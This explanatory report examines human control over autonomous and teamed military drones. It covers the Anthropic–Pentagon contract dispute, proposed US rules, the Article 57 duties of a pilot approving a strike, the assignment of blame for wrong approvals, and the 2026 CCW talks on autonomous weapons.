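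Seventeen former national security officials asked the full court to reconsider. They argued that the Pentagon had made its decision before finding reasons for it, and that companies would stop building in safeguards if they could lose their contracts over any safeguard the department disliked. On 18 November the administration urged the court to refuse, saying that the case raises no legal question of wide importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the court still hadn't decided. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

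The appeal concerns procurement law, so its outcome won't decide whether a person must approve an attack. The dispute does confirm that, under the directive, the department can regard a fully autonomous weapon that passes the senior review as lawful, so "all lawful uses" includes it. That doesn't prove the department plans to build one with Claude, since a military might reject a supplier's veto on principle.

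Both sides are partly right about control. Engineers who know that a model is unreliable for a task should say so, or commanders will be responsible for a fault they can't see. But a contract clause is a poor substitute for a public rule, because the department can buy from a company with fewer scruples, and NSPM-11 directs it to keep several suppliers.

### Proposals to tighten the rule

Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to ensure that humans keep authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). By July, a Senate panel had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons (Arms Control Association, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The panel's approval did not make the rules law, and in October the Center for American Progress' *Congress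 Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still urged Congress to include strong safeguards in the final act.

The military objection to a statute is that Congress can't revise it as fast as weapons change, but supporters favor a statute because it is slow to change. The statute's effect would depend on its wording. "Ultimate human responsibility", the phrase in the headline, could describe a general who is accountable for a drone's attacks without having approved any of them.

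Another approach is to update the directive's definitions. Tan (2026) argues for this in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* and calls the lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means a critical gap.

The US could redefine human judgment to cover the whole engagement, from the search for a target to the end of the attack. At present, a programme can cite human judgment at the moment of target selection and ignore what came before. It would then also have to show who decided where the drone flew, which tracks the pilot saw first, and what would make the drone break off. This would reveal the choices that software makes before a pilot presses "approve".

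Officers can object that nobody can supervise a weapon every second. A missile in flight may be impossible to recall, and a duty to stay in contact would let an enemy stop every attack with a jammer. The objection is valid against a definition that requires a person to act at every stage, but not against one that requires a person to have set the limits for every stage, which commanders could do before take-off. Under this weaker definition, however, a force could claim that human judgment fully covered an attack on any bomber in a large area. To prevent that, the definition would need to keep the directive's distinction between a specific group of targets and a general class.

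A simpler proposal is a minimum decision window, which would keep the "approve" button disabled for, say, five seconds after a target appears on the pilot's screen. It would be easy to build and test, and it would stop reflexive approvals.

Pilots would object that five seconds can be fatal, since two jets closing at 540 metres a second come 2.7 kilometres nearer in that time. The objection is decisive when a missile is aimed at the fighter, so a five-second window would need an exception like the one the directive already makes for defence. The objection is much weaker when a drone is far ahead of its pilot, because waiting then usually risks only the drone. The clock could also start when the pilot first sees the track, so that a pilot who has followed a bomber for a minute doesn't have to wait again.

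The larger problem is that a five-second delay may achieve very little. The French aircrew in Hurault's study took nearly eight seconds over each answer on their first flight and still did no better than guessing. If four requests arrive together and their clocks run at the same time, all four buttons unlock after five seconds, and the pilot has had an average of 1.25 seconds for each. Running the clocks one after another would give the pilot five seconds for each target but take 20 seconds in all. Even then, the pilot could wait for each button to unlock without thinking about the target.

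A performance test would serve the directive's purpose better. Testers could plant known errors among a weapon's recommendations before it enters service, as instructors could in pilots' training. The directive already requires proof, at the second review, that displays and training allow human judgment, so officials could demand such a test without changing the standard. The military could reasonably object to the cost, because testers would have to repeat the test after major software changes. Semi-autonomous drones would also go untested, because they don't go through the senior review. For teamed aircraft, extending the test to semi-autonomous weapons would probably do more good than a new definition of "appropriate".

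### How easily each rule can change

The statements that Americans hear about human control have very different standing.

| Kind of rule | Example | What it asks of a person | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Kelly's provision, if Congress enacts it | To keep authority over lethal force | Congress and the president, or Congress alone by overriding a veto |
| Presidential order | NSPM-11 | Nothing specific about approving attacks | The president |
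| Department policy | Directive 3000.09 | Appropriate judgment and care | The department's leaders; the deputy secretary can waive the senior review |
| Programme practice | How a CCA receives permission to fire | To authorise the engagement | The Air Force, perhaps with new software |
| Official assurance | "A human is always in the loop" | To take part in every critical decision | Any later spokesperson |

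The firmest promises are in the bottom rows, which are the easiest to change. The Air Force's statement that a CCA "will not autonomously employ weapons" goes further than the directive, but the directive doesn't require the Air Force to keep that promise. The upper rows aren't very stable either. NSPM-11 rescinded the previous administration's memorandum on the same subject in one line, and it states that it creates no rights enforceable against the government in court.

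Written guidance doesn't always reach the people building the weapons. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four of the ten officials said their project's requirements didn't match the department's six principles for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anybody would keep monitoring the system once it was in use. The office that teaches the principles had filled three of its ten posts.

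Ten projects are too few to represent all 300, some were at an early stage, and most had taken at least first steps. The six principles also come from a 2021 memo, and Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, stressed that a memo is weaker than a department instruction. Directive 3000.09 is a formal policy with named officials responsible for it, so programmes may follow it more closely. That is hard to confirm because of the lack of public information about its reviews.

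If the Air Force loaded new software that let CCAs choose their own targets within an area, it would turn a semi-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one. Under the directive, the under secretaries and the vice chairman would have to approve that change before development and again before the aircraft entered service, unless the new use fitted an exemption or the deputy secretary granted a waiver. The directive update ordered in June could keep or remove this requirement.

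## What international law and the treaty talks ask of the human decision

A government can change its own policy on autonomous weapons, but the law of war applies regardless. That law places duties on the people who plan or decide on an attack, including a pilot leading an armed drone.

The main treaty is Additional Protocol I of 1977, which added rules on the conduct of attacks to the Geneva Conventions. The United States is not a party, but it accepts much the same standard as customary law, as the lawyer Davit Khachatryan explains in *Clarity and Consequence* (2025), published by the Lieber Institute, which studies the law of war at West Point.

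The Protocol forbids attacks on civilians (distinction) and excessive harm to them (proportionality). Article 57 also requires attackers to take precautions and constant care to spare civilians. They must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm low, and call off the attack if the target turns out not to be military or the harm would be excessive.

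A precaution is feasible if it is practically possible in the circumstances, taking into account both humanitarian and military considerations. Khachatryan stresses that Article 57 requires diligence, not success, so a pilot who was careful but still hit the wrong vehicle may have complied with it.

### A launcher beside a building

Suppose a drone reports a missile launcher parked beside a two-storey building, with 90 per cent confidence. The drone is 30 kilometres away, and its picture is too coarse to show people. The pilot can approve a missile strike now or first send the drone to within ten kilometres, where its camera would show the launcher clearly and anyone outside the building. Flying that much closer takes 74 seconds at 270 metres a second.

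Distinction depends first on what the vehicle is. A well-drilling lorry also carries a long mast folded along its back, so a classifier could mistake it for a launcher. The pilot has to judge the building separately and, if it looks like a house, treat it as civilian unless there is evidence that the enemy is using it. The building's civilian status doesn't forbid an attack on the launcher, but the pilot then has to count the people inside when judging proportionality.

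The pilot can't yet make that judgement, because the building may be empty or may hold a family. The military advantage is uncertain too, since destroying a loaded launcher about to fire on a town achieves more than destroying an empty one. Software can estimate how far the blast would reach, but deciding whether four deaths would be excessive requires weighing them against the value of the attack, which no sensor can measure.

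The closer look would help with both duties, so the pilot must order it if it is feasible. If the launcher is standing still and no air defences are near, the main drawback is a 74-second delay, and the pilot has no good reason to skip the look. If the launcher has raised its missile, people may die while the drone is moving, and approving the attack on the existing evidence could be lawful.

The case is hardest when an air-defence battery covers the road. The danger to the crew would be a strong reason to keep a crewed aircraft away. Sending a drone risks only an expensive machine, so more precautions become feasible. An air force still isn't obliged to sacrifice a drone for every doubtful label, because it may need the drone to protect people later that day.

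Suppose that ten of 100 sightings like this one are not launchers, and that a closer look would catch eight of those ten errors but give five real launchers time to escape. Looking first would then reduce the number of wrong vehicles hit from ten to two. Article 57 gives no formula for weighing wrong strikes against escaped launchers. But a pilot who skipped the look when nothing was urgent could hardly claim to have done everything feasible.

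The duty to call off an attack continues after the pilot approves it. If children leave the building while the drone is flying to its firing position, the pilot must be able to stop the attack, which requires a working radio link. A force that lets drones finish approved attacks without a link has to meet this duty in advance, mainly by limiting how long each approval lasts.

The first American Collaborative Combat Aircraft carry air-to-air missiles, and the Protocol's wording for air operations is slightly different. Article 57 requires "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian deaths, including when a contact might be an airliner. Lawyers usually read this as a little less demanding than doing everything feasible.

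### The argument that drones raise the standard

Khachatryan uses the YFQ-44A to argue that teaming could help pilots obey Article 57. He starts from the legal rule that attackers are judged on the information reasonably available to them at the time, so less is expected of a pilot who is dodging missiles and can see little.

Drones could reduce that confusion by flying ahead, provoking enemy radars into switching on and drawing fire that would otherwise force the pilot to manoeuvre. Their sensors could also reveal threats earlier, and their software could take over tasks such as navigation. A pilot who isn't under fire can compare sensor readings, check for civilians and abandon the attack if something looks wrong.

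But the law requires more of a pilot who can do more. A mistake that nobody could have foreseen in a chaotic fight becomes a failure of diligence if a drone had already sent a clear picture. Khachatryan calls this the "accountability paradox". The legal rule itself stays the same, but what it requires depends on the circumstances.

As law, this is convincing, and the launcher example bears it out. The weaker part is the premise that the pilot will get the extra time and use it. Suppose a pilot without drones has 12 seconds to judge one target, and drones add 30 seconds by drawing fire. With one target, the pilot now has 42 seconds. If the drones' sensors also find three more targets, the pilot has 10.5 seconds for each, less than before. If *T* is the original time and *G* the time gained, teaming leaves more time per target only when the number of targets is below

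1 + *G*/*T*,

which is 3.5 in this example. Air forces want drones partly so that they can attack more targets, so some of the time gained will probably go on extra attacks.

The human also has to understand the situation in the time available, and hours of video did not give the commander in Uruzgan that understanding. Khachatryan himself warns of automation bias, in which a pilot comes to trust a drone that has drawn fire successfully and may then accept its target labels too easily. Jamming or deception could also corrupt the data the drone sends. An investigator might then blame the pilot for missing the fault, reasoning that the drone was supposed to make the situation clearer.

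He therefore wants those who claim that drones improve precautions to prove it in trials with jamming, decoys and civilians mixed in among the targets. Testers would deliberately make the software misclassify some objects to see whether operators noticed. They would also have to guarantee how fast an override takes effect when the enemy is jamming the radio. The trials made public so far fall far short of this standard, so the claim that teaming improves precautions remains a prediction.

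The argument that information creates duties could also give an air force an incentive to choose displays that show its pilots less. Article 57 partly guards against this because its duty to verify falls on those who "plan or decide upon" an attack, a group that includes more people than the pilot. Staff who chose a display that hid the building would have to explain why showing it wasn't feasible.

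### Who answers for a wrong approval

Now suppose the pilot approves the missile without the closer look, the "launcher" is a drilling rig, and three workers die.

Philosophers who write about autonomous weapons worry about a *responsibility gap*. Andreas Matthias coined the term for machines that learn, whose behavior neither the maker nor the user can fully predict. If a weapon selected its own target, the engineers could say they had warned of errors, and the commander could say nobody knew which object it would attack. Punishing the machine would be meaningless, so if both excuses are sound, nobody can be held responsible for the deaths.

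The pilot's approval seems to close this gap, since a person chose to attack that vehicle. But it may also make the pilot what Madeleine Elish calls a *moral crumple zone*, a person blamed for other people's failures. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light on the control panel went out when the system signalled a valve to close, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed. It was stuck open, and much of the blame fell on them. A pilot who reads "launcher, 98 per cent" on a screen could be in the same position.

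Whether the pilot deserves the blame depends on what the pilot could have known and done. If the pilot had 74 seconds available and nothing was urgent, the pilot broke Article 57 and should face discipline. A war crime is harder to prove, because the most relevant ones generally require that the attacker meant to attack civilians or knew the harm would be excessive. If the pilot was also handling approval requests from three other drones, or the software never showed that a closer look was possible, most of the fault is not the pilot's.

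Responsibility may lie with the commander. A commander who gave one pilot eight drones, knowing that this left a few seconds for each decision, helped plan an attack without feasible verification. Under the doctrine of *command responsibility*, in Articles 86 and 87 of the Protocol, superiors are also responsible if they knew, or should have concluded from information they had, that subordinates were breaking the law or about to, and didn't do what they could to stop or punish it. The Cove recommends that Australian officers study this doctrine now, because they may have to answer for recommendations from software they "neither built nor reviewed".

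Command responsibility fits software badly because the doctrine applies only when a subordinate breaks the law. Khachatryan compares a pilot supervising drones to a commander with "effective control", while accepting that machines are not legal agents. The comparison is a useful reminder that pilots must supervise. But a classifier can't commit a crime, and if the pilot took care and made an honest mistake, the pilot didn't commit one either, so the commander has no subordinate's crime to answer for.

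The developer may know the most about the fault but be the hardest to hold legally responsible. Article 36 of the Protocol requires states to review the legality of new weapons. The Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design I* (2026), by Gerald Mako, argues that this review works only if reviewers can predict, explain and trace what the software does, so developers should make this possible from the start. He cites Shield AI's Hivemind as an example because it records what it did and separate monitors keep its behaviour within set limits.

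These features help an investigator, but they don't show whether the software can tell a drilling rig from a launcher. Mako accepts that automation bias and companies' secrecy about their algorithms remain problems.

The state, not the company, is responsible for the review, and victims who sue the company are unlikely to win. Relatives of people killed when the *Vincennes* shot down an airliner sued the US government and companies that had helped build the ship's Aegis system. A US appeals court ruled against them in 1992 because US law bars claims arising from combat.

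That leaves the state, which is responsible under the Protocol for everything members of its armed forces do and may owe compensation for breaches. State responsibility is the best protection against both the gap and the crumple zone because nobody has to prove which individual was guilty. But if everyone took all feasible precautions, there may have been no breach, and the state may owe the workers' families nothing under the treaty. It could still compensate them without admitting liability, as the United States did for the airliner's victims in 1996.

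Assigning blame fairly would require good records. Khachatryan proposes a tamper-evident file for each attack that records the software version, the sensor data sent to the pilot, the time of each warning, and any override or hesitation. With that file, an investigator could tell a pilot who ignored clear information from one who never received it.

### The talks in Geneva

States have spent more than a decade discussing autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties work by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

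In 2023 the parties told a group of government experts to agree on elements of a possible instrument, without deciding whether it would be binding. The group's chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, worked from a draft known as the rolling text. *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025) includes the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which is much like Britain's formula.

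Governments in the treaty talks disagreed about when a person must exercise control over a weapon. *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, published by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, reproduces questions the chair put to governments in 2025. He asked whether a person must always exercise control while a weapon selects and attacks its target, or could sometimes exercise it before the weapon selects anything. On the second view, a pilot might exercise enough control by sending a drone to destroy any launcher in a valley.

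In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 states that were ready to negotiate from the rolling text. The Cove describes their statement as a call for meaningful human control, but the passages quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) are about starting negotiations. By September 2026 more than 70 states supported using the group's work as a basis for negotiations.

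In an August 2026 working paper, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) called for stricter rules, including a ban on autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly. Other autonomous weapons would be allowed to attack only "military objectives by nature", meaning things that are military in themselves. A missile launcher qualifies, but a house that the enemy uses as a command post doesn't, because only its present use makes it a target. The ICRC also urged states to negotiate a binding treaty in 2027.

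Georgia Hinds, a Red Cross legal adviser, said in NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) that leaving life-and-death decisions to an algorithm is an ethical problem that better technology can't fix. Her reason for human control would still apply if a classifier made no errors, unlike General Jobe's.

Russia saw no need for new restrictions. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting, records its argument that existing law already covers these weapons and that the weapons could make attacks more lawful. Russia agreed that human control matters but wanted each state to decide what form it takes, which would let a state describe almost any arrangement as human control.

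The experts adopted a final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after weakening it. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair said he had deleted one paragraph because some delegations rejected "shall" as sounding like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening existing duties. Austria, which said the paragraph had dealt with manufacturing among other matters, regretted the deletion and later complained that a few delegations had demanded major changes at the last minute. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) describes the report as weaker than the discussions behind it, but good enough to start negotiations.

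Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations, while the United States proposed five years of talks on optional guidelines. The Review Conference in November didn't start negotiations. In the early hours of 21 November, the parties instead agreed to spend two years "elaborating" a possible accord by 2028, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The accord may or may not be binding. Business Standard's *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them.

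Some observers want to negotiate outside the convention, as supporters of a landmine ban did in the 1990s. No country could then veto the treaty, so those that agreed could adopt stricter rules. But the United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty, and if they also stayed out of a treaty on autonomous weapons, it would not bind three of the countries building uncrewed combat jets.

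### Does the agreed text cover a teamed aircraft?

If a person chooses a drone's targets, the September text may not cover the drone at all. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) makes the general point that a remotely operated drone needn't be an autonomous weapon, since a person may make every decision about targets and force.

The text characterises these weapons by what they can do. Before the report was adopted, the chair put his understanding of the wording on record, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript of the session. He said the group had considered definitions based on a weapon's purpose or main function but had not adopted them. He also said that a "specific group of targets" means a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have picked out themselves, such as a particular formation. If they name only a category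 and the machine chooses within it, the weapon is still covered.

This closely matches the US directive on groups of targets. The two differ on a drone that could choose its own targets but waits for permission. The directive can treat such a drone as semi-autonomous if the military intends to use it that way, but the chair's emphasis on capability suggests that the September text covers it.

| The drone | Covered by the September text? | Would human approval satisfy the text? |
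|---|---|---|
| Can attack only a target that a person has selected | Probably not | Nothing to satisfy beyond existing law |
| Can select targets itself, but waits for approval of each one | Probably, because of its capability | Probably |
| Attacks any launcher it finds in an area | Yes | States disagree on whether limits set beforehand are enough |

So a teamed aircraft with human release authority would probably comply, either because it meets the text's requirement for control and human judgment or because the text doesn't cover it. In the first row, a pilot who approves every label without looking would raise no question under the text, though the attack could still violate Article 57.

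Turkey, which is developing the Kızılelma, sought to preserve the option in the third row. In a statement recorded in the same transcript, its delegate said the text allows autonomous functions, including for self-protection, within limits a person authorised earlier. Turkey also denied that the text creates new legal standards or requires constant direct control. This is one state's reading, but the text's adoption by consensus is weak evidence against it, since Turkey stated its reading before joining.

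The text is weakest on the quality of an approval. The chair told delegates that he had changed one paragraph because understanding is "difficult to ensure", so the text instead requires that a weapon's use and effects *can* be understood. That is reasonable to ask of engineers, who can't guarantee that a pilot will understand the weapon. But a pilot may still approve an attack in two seconds without understanding a weapon that meets this requirement. When presenting the report, the chair mentioned measures on how people exercise control, but no minimum time for a decision, limit on the number of drones or test of how many errors a person catches.

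States have until 2028 to add something more exact, and The Cove offers a model, a set of five questions that a legal officer would put to a commander. The first is whether evidence "independent of the AI" shows that the target is lawful. The last is "If you had ten more seconds, what would you ask before authorisation?" In the launcher case, the pilot has no independent evidence and would want to know who is in the building, so the answers would support sending the drone closer.
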